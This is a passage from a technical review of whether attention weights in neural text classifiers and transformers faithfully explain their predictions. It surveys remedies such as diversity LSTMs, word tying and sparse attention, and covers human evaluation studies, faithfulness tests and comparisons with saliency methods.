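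Agreement with gradient scores is a more independent check. Replacing the ordinary LSTM with the diversity LSTM raised the average Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradient scores from 0.71 to 0.83 on SST, from 0.80 to 0.89 on IMDB and from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. The ordinary LSTM's correlations on SST and IMDB are well above the Kendall correlations of about 0.4 that Jain and Wallace reported, which lends some support to the complaint that unimportant words added noise to their results.

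None of this guarantees that a hidden state represents its own word. In "not a good film", the hidden state at "good" could point in a different direction from the others and still encode the negation. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore also trained a program to select a small set of words from which each classifier could still predict accurately, and measured how much attention those words received. On SST, their share of the attention rose from 35% to 62%, although the set shrank from 24% of the words to 17.5%. On Amazon, their share rose only from 35% to 40% while the set grew from 16% to 24%, so the attention per selected word fell. Attention relative to the size of the set increased on six of the eight single-text datasets.

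The diversity LSTM also reduced the attention given to punctuation in Yelp reviews from 28.6% in the ordinary LSTM to 3.1%, though punctuation marks made up 11% of the tokens. The higher figure may still have accurately reflected the hidden states, even though it looks wrong on an attention map. An LSTM has read the whole sentence by the time it reaches a full stop, so its hidden state there is likely to summarize the sentence.

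### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder worked on the relation between a hidden state and its word instead of the relation between hidden states. They argued that nothing in text classification rewards a BiLSTM for remembering which word it read at each position, so it discards whatever the label doesn't require. They compared four ways of making it remember:

- joining the word vector $e_t$ to the hidden state (concatenation);
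- adding the word vector to the hidden state (a residual connection);
- penalising the average squared distance $\lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$ between them (tying);
- hiding 15% of the words and training the encoder to guess them as a second task (masked words).

They then shuffled the attention weights of the trained models. The table shows the resulting loss in F1 score, in percentage points, for the models with additive attention.

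| Dataset | Ordinary BiLSTM | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| Anaemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

Tying made the predictions depend more on the weights on every dataset and lowered the F1 score by at most 1.2 points. Concatenation made a clear difference only on 20 Newsgroups. Adding the word vector had similar effects to concatenation, even though it gave the hidden states the most information about their words. On SST, it raised the estimated mutual information between hidden states and their words from 2.3 to 5.1, compared with 4.9 for tying. So it isn't enough for the hidden state to contain the word, because the readout can still use the contextual part. The tying penalty works better because it limits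 how much other information the hidden state contains.

With tying, the average readout score, which is the probability from a single position, fell from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST and from 0.89 to 0.62 on AG News. Neutral words moved towards the decision boundary, so fewer positions could produce the prediction alone.

Tutek and Šnajder recommend tying or masked words to anyone who wants to read attention weights as explanations, but they call the result "by no means foolproof". Their datasets didn't record which words should matter, and a prediction that is sensitive to the weights doesn't prove that the weights pick out the right words. Preliminary tests with deeper encoders were also discouraging. With three recurrent layers instead of one, shuffling the ordinary model's weights lowered performance by only 0.7 points on SST and 1.4 on IMDB. With tying, the drop on IMDB was 21.3 points with three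 layers, compared with 43.3 with one.

Chrysostomou and Aletras added context-free information in a different place. They multiplied each term of the weighted sum by a learned score $s(x_t)$ that depends only on the word:

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, s(x_t)\, h_t$$

The remedy helps explanations that combine attention weights with gradients much more than it helps attention maps alone. With the simplest version of the score and an LSTM encoder, the share of words they had to delete to flip a decision fell from 44% to 20% when they ranked words by attention weight times gradient. When they ranked by attention weight alone, it fell only from 56% to 48%, and deleting just the top word flipped 4.8% of decisions, down from 6.2%. This makes sense because the hidden state now enters the sum with the coefficient $\alpha_t s(x_t)$. The gradient includes the effect of $s(x_t)$, but an attention map of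 $\alpha_t$ leaves it out, so the map no longer even shows how the model composed the embedding.

### When the pattern of weights carries the answer

Besides similar hidden states, combinatorial shortcuts can let evidence bypass the highlighted words. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes these shortcuts. For example, a classifier might put its attention weight on the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The attention layer would then have already classified the text, and a readout that can tell the two positions apart would need only the location of the weight, even if the highlighted word were as uninformative as "the".

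To see whether training produces such shortcuts, they built a film-review classifier whose attention could reach only nine tokens: the first five of the review and the letters A, B, C and D, which were the same for every review. The query came from the whole text. The letters contain no information about any particular review, so a model that attended to informative tokens should have ignored them. The table shows the average share of attention the letters received before and after two remedies. The simple readout adds up the weighted vectors, and the other readout is a recurrent convolutional network that takes word order into account.

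| Readout | Class | Ordinary training | Random weights first | Reweighted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | 68.3% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Sum | Negative | 93.5% | 20.6% | 6.7% |
| Recurrent convolutional | Positive | 17.0% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| Recurrent convolutional | Negative | 85.2% | 15.7% | 20.8% |

With the sum, nearly all of this attention went to A in positive reviews and to B, C and D in negative reviews. Bai and colleagues suggest that it went to A in positive reviews because A's pretrained word vector was slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other three letters were closer to "bad".

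Many standard measures would miss this. If A has a positive readout score and a large weight, the contribution formula assigns it much of the logit, and erasing its weight may well flip the decision. Both results are correct about the vector at A, but they leave out that A has a large weight because of the rest of the review, which acts through the attention scores. Gradient scores that hold the weights fixed also omit this effect.

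Both remedies are meant to stop the readout from learning to infer the label from the weights. In one, Bai and colleagues trained the readout with random weights, froze it, and then trained the attention layer. In the other, they gave each training example with label $y$ and weights $m$ an importance of $P(y)/P(y \mid m)$. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive but 90% of those with a certain pattern of weights are. Positive reviews with that pattern then get an importance of 0.56 and negative ones 5, so the pattern no longer predicts the label. With the recurrent convolutional readout, this made the letters' share almost equal in the two classes, so the share no longer indicated the label. The share in positive reviews rose from 17.0% to 20.5%, which would look like a failure if considered alone.

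They also tested the remedies on a system that selects ten words of an IMDB review to explain another classifier's prediction. When the selector was given that prediction, the classifier produced the same output from the ten words alone in only 48.8% of cases. Starting with random weights raised this to 97.1%, and reweighting raised it to 94.3%. These figures are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem, because a selector given a "positive" prediction can pick ten positive words whether or not they determined the original output. On images of handwritten digits, starting with random weights lowered the figure from 94.9% to 66.3%.

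The film-review experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a shortcut, but not how common shortcuts are. The letters were unusually useful because only five real words were available. A BiLSTM classifier can attend to the whole text, so such a shortcut would help it less. However, its attention scores also depend on context and could encode the label in the same way.

### Constraining the weights instead

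Many researchers have hoped that sparse attention would be easier to interpret. Sparsemax replaces the softmax with the set of weights closest to the raw scores, which usually makes many weights exactly zero. For example, softmax turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax turns them into 1, 0 and 0.

Meister and colleagues found that this helped with hidden states but did not consistently help with words. The table gives Kendall correlations between a BiLSTM's attention weights and gradient scores.

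| Dataset | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| SST | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The near-perfect agreement on hidden states is partly automatic, because an attention weight of zero makes the gradient zero too. The agreement is weaker for the input words, because each hidden state still draws on many of them. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the input words influenced a hidden state, on a scale from 0 (all the influence comes from one word) to 1 (every word has equal influence). The averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.68 to 0.91 with sparsemax.

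They suspect that sparse attention may encourage the encoder to mix in more context, since fewer positions have to carry all the evidence. On IMDB, the correlation between attention and word importance fell as sparsity increased. They also write that the words' influence on the output became more dispersed, but the correlations they report for this, −0.68 to −0.94 for the BiLSTM, have the opposite sign to what that claim implies. The evidence that sparsity makes the problem worse is therefore mixed, though there is little sign that it solves it.

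*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a pretrained transformer's attention sparse without raising its original loss. The model then uses far fewer attention heads and connections for a task, which makes its computation easier to trace, but the paper warns against treating the result as a complete explanation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need for this extra training as the method's main limitation.

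Researchers can also train the weights to match words that people have marked as reasons, though the model's readout may still not use those words. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), this training made attention agree better with the words the model relied on in one collection of texts, even with only a few marked examples. In another collection, MPQA, the trained weights still weren't faithful.

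Lin and colleagues' penalty on overlapping hops belongs with these methods. It depends only on the attention matrix $A$, whereas conicity depends only on the hidden states $H$. If every hidden state in a text were the same vector, all thirty rows of $M = AH$ would equal that vector, even if each hop put all its weight on a different word and the penalty were zero. The penalty therefore doesn't address the problem that Mohankumar and colleagues identified.

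A penalty on the attention weights that makes each hop concentrate on one position might further weaken the link between hidden states and their input words, by the same reasoning that Meister and colleagues apply to sparse attention. Such a hop is most useful if the encoder has gathered evidence at that position. A model could combine this penalty with one on the hidden states.

### Does a repaired model explain the original?

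Madsen and colleagues object to using adversarially trained models to judge attention, because changing the training objective produces a different model from the standard BiLSTM being studied. The same objection applies to attempts to restore the link, since a diversity LSTM's attention maps describe its own predictions, not those of the standard BiLSTM.

The ordinary LSTM and the diversity LSTM can make different predictions even though their accuracy is similar. On SST, the ordinary LSTM is wrong on 18.2% of sentences and the diversity LSTM on 20.05%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 1.8% to 38% of sentences, depending on how much their errors overlap. Even where they agree, they may reach the same prediction in different ways, since lowering the conicity is meant to change how the model stores evidence.

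Tying each hidden state to its word, or pushing the hidden states apart from one another, made the predictions depend more on the attention weights. This supports the view that the encoder had been weakening the link. But retraining changes many things at once, so it can't show how much of the original maps' failure on any particular text came from the encoder.

Someone who needs explanations can use the repaired model for the predictions as well, so that both come from the same model. The diversity LSTM is only 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary LSTM on the diabetes summaries, but almost five points less accurate on questions about CNN articles. On SST, a model that processes each word separately is just as accurate as either repaired LSTM, and its attention weights refer to single words without any repair. A map of those weights would still leave out the readout scores.

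## Do people find attention maps convincing or useful?

Some researchers ask people to rate attention maps, or check whether the maps highlight the words that people would choose. These studies measure whether a map is plausible or useful, not whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need an explanation.

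### Attention to punctuation

Mohankumar and colleagues first measured plausibility without human raters. They assumed that in a plausible map, attention should fall on words relevant to the task and not on punctuation. They labelled every token with its part of speech and added up the attention each part of speech received across the test set. The table compares the ordinary LSTM with the diversity LSTM, which they trained to make the hidden states in a text less alike.

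| Dataset | Punctuation's share of tokens | Share of attention, ordinary LSTM | Share of attention, diversity LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 11.0% | 28.6% | 3.1% |
| Amazon | 10.5% | 34.0% | 13.8% |
| Quora question pairs | 11.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% |

In the ordinary LSTM, the average punctuation mark in an Amazon review gets more than four times as much attention as the average word. The diversity LSTM moves much of this attention to words that a reader would expect to matter. Adjectives get 49% more attention than in the ordinary LSTM, averaged over four sentiment datasets, and nouns get more in the other single-text tasks. On Amazon, however, punctuation's share of the attention is still slightly larger than its share of the tokens.

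The assumption about punctuation is reasonable but not always right, because an exclamation mark can be good evidence of a reviewer's mood. These totals count exclamation marks and commas together.

### Which map people prefer

Mohankumar and colleagues then asked people to compare the two models' maps. They drew 200 examples from each of four test sets and recruited 15 in-house annotators, all computer science graduates. Three annotators judged each example, and the majority decided. The annotators saw the text, both predictions and both maps. They chose which map better explained the prediction overall, which better covered all the necessary words (completeness) and which better avoided unnecessary words (correctness). They could skip an example if they had no clear preference. The table shows how often they preferred the diversity LSTM's map.

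| Dataset | Overall | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 72.3% | 64.9% | 89.5% |
| SNLI | 62.2% | 67.7% | 61.1% |
| Quora question pairs | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| bAbI, first task | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.0% |

On Yelp, the preference is strongest for avoiding unnecessary words, which fits the drop in attention to punctuation. The near-unanimous result on bAbI makes sense because a single sentence in each short, artificial story answers the question, so annotators can see at once whether a map highlights it.

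These percentages compare two maps, so they do not show that either was good. An annotator who found both maps poor could only pick the less bad one or skip the example. The study also had no control map made without the model, such as one that shaded every word on a list of opinion words.

### Comparison with human attention

Researchers can also record which words people attend to and compare those with a model's weights. Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016) presented a crowdsourced dataset for this purpose in *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification*, a year before Lin and colleagues published their embedding.

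*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) compared attention in models that answer questions about a text with records of where people looked. Among LSTMs and convolutional networks, those whose attention was more similar to human attention performed better. XLNet, a transformer, performed best, but its performance was not related to this similarity. A model can therefore perform well even if its attention map doesn't resemble human reading.

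In text classification, *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) found that attention generally matched human highlights better than gradient-based explanations did. The closest match came from a combination of attention heads trained to help a second model predict the first model's outputs, though the best single head did about as well. The training used no human highlights. The paper presents this as evidence that explanations which help predict a model's outputs also tend to look sensible to people.

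That may hold mainly when a model relies on the same evidence a person would. If a sentiment classifier relied on a director's name, a faithful map would shade the name. Few people would highlight the name as a reason, so the map would be less similar to human attention.

### Medical experts reading highlighted abstracts

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested attention maps with five medical experts from different specialties, who were doing their normal kind of work. Each expert classified 200 articles, 1,000 in total, as systematic reviews, broad syntheses, randomised trials, non-randomised trials or articles to exclude. Doctors who base treatment on published research need to know what type of study an article reports, because some types provide stronger evidence than others.

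The participants worked on Epistemonikos, a website that many physicians use to find medical evidence. A browser extension added the predicted study type, the model's probability for that prediction, and highlights in the abstract. The predictions came from an XLNet model that Carvallo and colleagues had trained on 399,737 documents. It had an average F1 score of 0.97 on another 18,854 documents. The highlights showed the attention weights in the model's last layer, averaged over the heads.

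The experts saw the abstracts in four forms:

- plain text, as a control;
- a darker background behind words with more attention;
- darker lettering for words with more attention;
- a bar under each word, with its length proportional to the attention weight.

After each article, participants rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the probability were. In a second phase, they could choose their preferred display or turn the highlights off, but the paper gives no counts of their choices.

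Ratings for the highlighted words were low, peaking at around 3. They varied with the type of article and the form of display. The table gives the average ratings for bars and for the displays that did significantly better than bars.

| Article type | Background | Lettering | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
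| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

Carvallo and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite order, because people judge lengths more accurately than shades. Apparently the experts did not want to read off precise weights. The result is also a reason for caution about helpfulness ratings in general. Every display used the same attention weights, so the differences in ratings came from presentation and cannot reflect how faithful the weights were.

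The probability, by contrast, received average ratings above 4 for every type of article and with every display. With a model this accurate, the prediction and its probability may be nearly all the help an expert needs. Highlights might be more useful on a task where the model is often wrong and the user has to decide when to overrule it.

The experts also filled in NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Average mental demand was lowest with background shading, at 37.2, compared with 46.1 for plain text and 48.5 for bars. Average frustration was lowest with plain text, at 27.8, compared with 30.3 for background shading and 49.4 for bars. The experts also rated their own performance highest with plain text. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this is because the experts were used to plain text. With five participants and standard deviations mostly between 15 and 30 points, these averages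 are very uncertain.

The small sample also limits what the ratings can show, since 200 ratings from one person mostly reflect that person's taste. More importantly, the study measured whether the experts felt helped, but did not report whether they classified articles more accurately or more quickly with highlights than without.

### Is a plausible map worth having?

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that an explanation can be valuable without being faithful. They draw partly on Riedl's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019), which compares machine explanations with the way people explain themselves. People cannot report the neural activity behind a decision, so when asked why they did something, they invent a plausible story that fits what they know about themselves. Listeners accept the story knowing that it isn't exact. Riedl cites evidence that similar rationales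 from machines make non-experts feel more trust and comfort when operating autonomous systems.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also cite Rudin's *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018) for a definition of explainability as a plausible but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of a decision. Under this definition, an explanation need not be unique, and the appropriate test is to ask people whether they find it plausible. Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter had done this, though Wiegreffe and Pinter listed it as future work.

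Their two sources don't give the argument enough support. Rudin uses the distinction to argue against relying on such explanations in high-stakes decisions. She reasons that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. She also objects that a map of where an image classifier is "looking" leaves out what the classifier does with that part of the image. Attention maps of text have the same gap because they omit the readout scores. Finally, she warns that papers that show maps only for correctly labelled examples create false confidence in both the method and the model.

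Riedl wants explanations to help users find a remedy when a system fails, but an explanation that is only plausible may point them to the wrong cause. Riedl leaves open how incorrect rationales affect trust, and expects rationales to be only part of the solution. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), which Riedl cites on trust, acknowledges that its method sacrifices an accurate view of the system's decision-making for speed. Greater trust is also a doubtful benefit in itself, because a map that raises trust in right and wrong predictions equally will lead people to accept more of the wrong ones.

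Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate how this could do harm with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. An obviously poor explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that persuasion may be a goal for whoever provides an explanation, but the user's goal is to understand the decision, including when it is wrong. In its hypothetical example, a reviewer likes a film about the history of Iran and is disappointed only that it is so short. A classifier labels the review negative because it associates "Iran" with negative reviews, but the explanation highlights "disappointed". The user sees an innocent mistake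 about one word and never learns of the prejudice. The paper concludes that pursuing plausibility in explanations is an ethical issue.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), some attention maps led people to believe that gender had not influenced a classifier's predictions when it had. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that fluent explanations written by language models can also be persuasive while hiding spurious correlations.

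Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument works best where nobody needs to know why the model made its prediction. If highlights help a doctor find the sentence that describes a trial's design, the doctor can read that sentence and judge the article directly. The map is then a reading aid, and it is useful if it saves time or prevents errors. The argument is a poor defence of using attention maps to check a model for bias, because the user then has no independent way to see what the model relied on.

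### What would show that maps help

Asking people to predict what the model will do is a better test of a map than asking whether they like it. Hase and Bansal used two such tasks in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict the output for an altered version of the input. Both tasks compare people's accuracy with and without explanations. None of the five explanation methods clearly improved both kinds of prediction on text. People's ratings of an explanation's quality also did not predict how much it helped with counterfactual simulation, so preference ratings like those on Yelp can't replace this kind of test.

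*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) used forward simulation to test attention. Thirty crowdworkers each read 60 film reviews. For 40 of the reviews, they saw the classifier's prediction with highlights from attention, LIME or a random choice of words, depending on their group. They then guessed the classifier's output on the other 20, without highlights. Average accuracy was 69% in the attention group, 68% in the LIME group and 75% in the random group. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the study provides no evidence that attention maps helped. However, it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

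Two features of this design are worth keeping. First, the experimenters chose reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. It was right on 93.5% of reviews, so in an ordinary sample people could predict its output very well just by judging the sentiment themselves. Second, the experimenters left out the highlights during the test, because highlights can give away the answer. If a map shades only "wonderful", people can guess that the output was positive without having learned how the classifier works.

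Attention did help when programs, rather than people, learned to predict the classifier's output. In the paper, a BiLSTM without attention, trained on 4,000 examples to imitate the classifier, reached 71.1% accuracy. Also training it to predict which words the classifier's attention highlighted raised this to 78.1%. Random highlights raised it to 75.8%, so much of the gain did not depend on which words were highlighted. With 8,000 examples, accuracy was 85.1% without highlights, 88.3% with attention and 86.4% with random highlights. The maps therefore contain some information about the classifier, but a program trained on thousands of maps can use patterns that a person is unlikely to find in 40. A later benchmark, *ALMANACS* (2023), found that attention explanations did not on average make two language models' answers easier to predict.

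Larger groups would help, and so would letting participants experiment with the text. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) proposes a design in which participants edit a text and watch the prediction and explanation change. Someone who suspects from a map that "waste" decided the prediction for a review can delete the word and see whether the prediction changes. But editing is informative even without a map, so the control group must be able to edit too. Another group should see similar highlights that don't come from the model, to separate the effect of the attention weights from the effect of highlighting itself.

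To show that attention maps help people correct a model, researchers would need a model with a known fault. They could train one classifier to rely on something irrelevant, such as the name of a hospital, and a second without that fault. Participants would have to identify the fault in the first and not report it in the second, because a map that makes people suspicious of every model is no help. Participants would then propose a correction, such as removing the hospital names and retraining, and the researchers would measure whether it reduced errors on new texts from other hospitals.

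## Do the findings hold for other tasks and for transformers?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from recurrent models, and most of it from models that classify a single text. Attention might explain more in tasks that depend on it more, such as comparing two sentences or translating one. It might also behave differently in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

### From one attention layer to many

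A BiLSTM classifier uses attention once, to pool hidden states that the encoder has finished computing. A transformer has no recurrent encoder and uses attention to build the hidden states themselves. Every token attends to every other token and to itself, although in models that generate text it can't attend to later tokens. From the vector $z_i$ at each position, each attention head $h$ computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that position $i$ gives position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

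$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q^h_i \cdot k^h_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad z_i' = z_i + \sum_h W^h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, v^h_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the keys, and $W^h$ converts a head's output back to the size of $z_i$. The first term of the second formula is the residual connection, which adds the old vector to the heads' outputs. A small network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure.

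The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 2,880 attention distributions for a text of 20 tokens, whereas the usual BiLSTM classifier produces one. BERT classifies a text from the final vector of a special classification token. That token's attention in the last layer is the closest counterpart to attention pooling, but the 11 earlier layers have mixed information between positions. A heavily weighted position may therefore carry information from other words, as in a BiLSTM. Residual connections also let information stay at a position and reach the output without passing through attention, so the attention weights don't reflect it.

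### Paired texts and translation

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, suspected that the early results might not hold beyond text classification. They trained recurrent models with additive attention on single texts, pairs of texts and English–German translation. They made the attention weights equal, either from the start of training or only afterwards, and in a separate test shuffled the learned weights. The table shows the losses in accuracy or, for translation, in BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100.

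| Dataset | Score with learned weights | Loss, retrained with equal weights | Loss, equal weights after training | Loss, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 75.7 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 41.0 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 61.1 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 27.6 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | 30.8 | 55.9 | 54.8 |
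| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | 10.4 | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| News Commentary (translation) | 12.6 | 8.7 | 11.8 | 12.1 |

Vashishth and colleagues explain this contrast by what the weights depend on. In a single-text classifier, the weights are a function of the same hidden states that they multiply. This makes attention a kind of gate, a standard component that lets some of its input through and holds back the rest. They argue that such weights "cannot be interpreted as attention" and do not reflect the model's reasoning. When the task involves a second text or a translation in progress, the weights also depend on that text or on the translation so far, so attention does not reduce to a gate.

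The losses on sentence pairs, however, have a simpler explanation. As Vashishth and colleagues describe the model, the classifier receives only the weighted sum over the first sentence, and the second sentence affects the output only by setting the weights. With equal weights, the second sentence therefore has no effect, so the model cannot judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Its accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three classes would give. The task itself does not require learned weights, since plain averaging reached 78.2% on SNLI in the comparison by Conneau and colleagues, where the classifier received embeddings of both sentences.

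This design also limits what an attention map can explain. If the first sentence says that a man is running and the second says that he is asleep, the map can highlight "running" but does not include "asleep". The readout has to infer how the sentences relate from the attention weights on the words of the first sentence, which resembles the combinatorial shortcuts that Bai and colleagues found.

Translation gives clearer evidence that attention weights matter. With equal weights, the decoder still receives an average of all the source states, along with its own previous state and the last word it produced. But retraining with equal weights lowers the BLEU score by a third on Multi30k and by more than two thirds on News Commentary, so the model clearly benefits from attending to different source words at different steps.

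A model can need attention without each weight being a good measure of a word's importance. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention matched leave-one-out scores less closely on CNN questions than on film-review sentences, even though the question-answering model depends much more on attention. The division between single and paired texts also doesn't always hold. Diabetes summaries are single texts, but making the weights equal in Tutek and Šnajder's trained classifier reduced its F1 score to zero.

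For each task, Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction, using 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. On IMDB, shuffling cut the share of examples where these words were relevant from 84% to 12%, but correct predictions fell only from 91% to 84%. On a bAbI question-answering task, correct predictions fell from 98% to 24%. The original weights usually highlighted relevant words in both tasks, but the model usually depended on those weights for a correct prediction only in the bAbI task.

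The last experiment used transformers. Shuffling the attention weights in one layer after another reduced performance substantially, even on single texts. The paper attributes this to the gate argument failing again, since each token's weights now depend on that token as well as on the one it attends to. Another possible reason is that only attention can carry information between positions in a transformer, whereas a BiLSTM's recurrent encoder has already done this before attention begins. Shuffling attention in several layers of a transformer therefore corrupts the hidden states as well as the final summary. The result shows that BERT needs its attention patterns as a whole, but it doesn't show that a word with a high weight in one head drove the prediction.

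### A weight has no sign

An attention weight can't be negative, so a map shades evidence for and against the predicted class alike. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. For each input, their test removes the word or image region to which an explanation gives the largest score in absolute value. It counts a violation if the score was positive but the model becomes more confident in its original prediction, or if the score was negative but the model becomes less confident. They averaged the results over three ways of removing the item: deleting it, setting the attention on it to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

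The test covered six tasks and nine datasets. The first column of results is for recurrent and convolutional text models and two older systems that answer questions about images. The second is for two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which also answer questions about images.

| Explanation | Violations, other attention models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
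| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Input times gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention times its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention times gradient, combined over all layers | – | 21.2% |

In the older models, removing the most heavily weighted item made the model more confident in nearly a third of cases. In the transformers, attention did barely better than random scores. The transformer figures don't directly measure text classifiers, and the two columns also differ in task, so we can't attribute the whole gap to architecture. But when Liu and colleagues added layers to their Yelp and SST models, violations rose for almost every method, which suggests that depth is part of the problem.

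The test also detects faults other than the missing sign. On AG News, attention weights failed the test in 28% of cases. Multiplying them by only the sign of the gradient reduced this to 18%, while multiplying them by only its size reduced it to 7%, even though the resulting scores are still never negative. Raw attention therefore failed on that dataset mostly because it picked the wrong word. On Yelp, the two changes helped about equally, reducing the failure rate from 31% to 16% and 15% respectively, and multiplying by the full gradient reduced it to 2%.

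A violation also doesn't prove that a position counted against the prediction. Suppose two positions have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and readout scores of 1 and 3. The logit is 1.8, and the first position contributes 0.6 of it. Erasing that position's weight moves all the weight to the second position, which raises the logit to 3. The test would record a violation, even though the map correctly showed that the first position supported the prediction.

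### Why not use saliency methods?

Bastings and Filippova think that much of the dispute comes from a poor choice of tool. In most papers that use attention as an explanation, the goal is to learn which input words mattered, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods, which include gradient and leave-one-out scores, were designed for this question and normally cover the whole path from the input words to the output, while attention covers one step of it. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and a single backward pass. They also find it odd that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradient scores when they could use those scores directly.

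There is little support for attention maps even in translation, where they first became popular. Bastings and Filippova cite Ding and colleagues (2019), who aligned source and translated words more accurately with saliency methods than with attention.

Their argument about which question to ask is convincing, but a developer can't learn from it which method gives the right answer, and they endorse none in particular. They acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable and that a list of scores for separate words can't fully explain a deep nonlinear model. In the retraining tests by Madsen and colleagues, gradient scores did not consistently beat attention.

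The best reason to still look at attention is to learn how a model moves information around. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Clark and colleagues (2019), who found heads in BERT that link verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners. A saliency score for each word could not reveal these patterns, but they describe the model in general and don't explain why it gave one review a particular label. Attention may also help people do tasks. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment by Strout and colleagues (2019) in which people completed a task faster with highlights from attention trained on human annotations than with highlights from ordinary or random attention.

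Attention can also be part of a saliency method. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) compares several such methods on BERT models trained to classify sentiment (SST-2 and IMDb) and news topics (AG News). In the simplest, a word's score is the attention it gets from the classification token, averaged over all layers and heads. A second method multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight and sets negative products to zero before averaging. The paper compares these two methods with random scores and with SHAP, which runs the model on many partly masked copies of the text.

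The F1 columns show how well the model reproduced its original predictions when given only the top 20% of tokens. The other columns show the average drop in the predicted class's score from masking the top tokens instead. Higher values are better in both.

| Method | SST-2, F1 | SST-2, drop | IMDb, F1 | IMDb, drop | AG News, F1 | AG News, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.630 | 0.070 | 0.570 | 0.039 | 0.746 | 0.020 |
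| Attention | 0.735 | 0.134 | 0.752 | 0.133 | 0.897 | 0.087 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.845 | 0.227 | 0.812 | 0.236 | 0.928 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.873 | 0.219 | 0.859 | 0.178 | 0.936 | 0.163 |

Attention alone is clearly better than chance but clearly worse than SHAP. Adding the gradient closes most of the gap, and on IMDb it produces a larger drop than SHAP does. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many runs. SHAP has an advantage in this comparison because both it and the test mask words.

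Eggen and colleagues present their scores as Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff among players. For the method in the table, they define the value of a group of words as the sum of the words' individual scores, so each word's Shapley value is just its original score, as they point out. The improvement over plain attention comes from the gradient.

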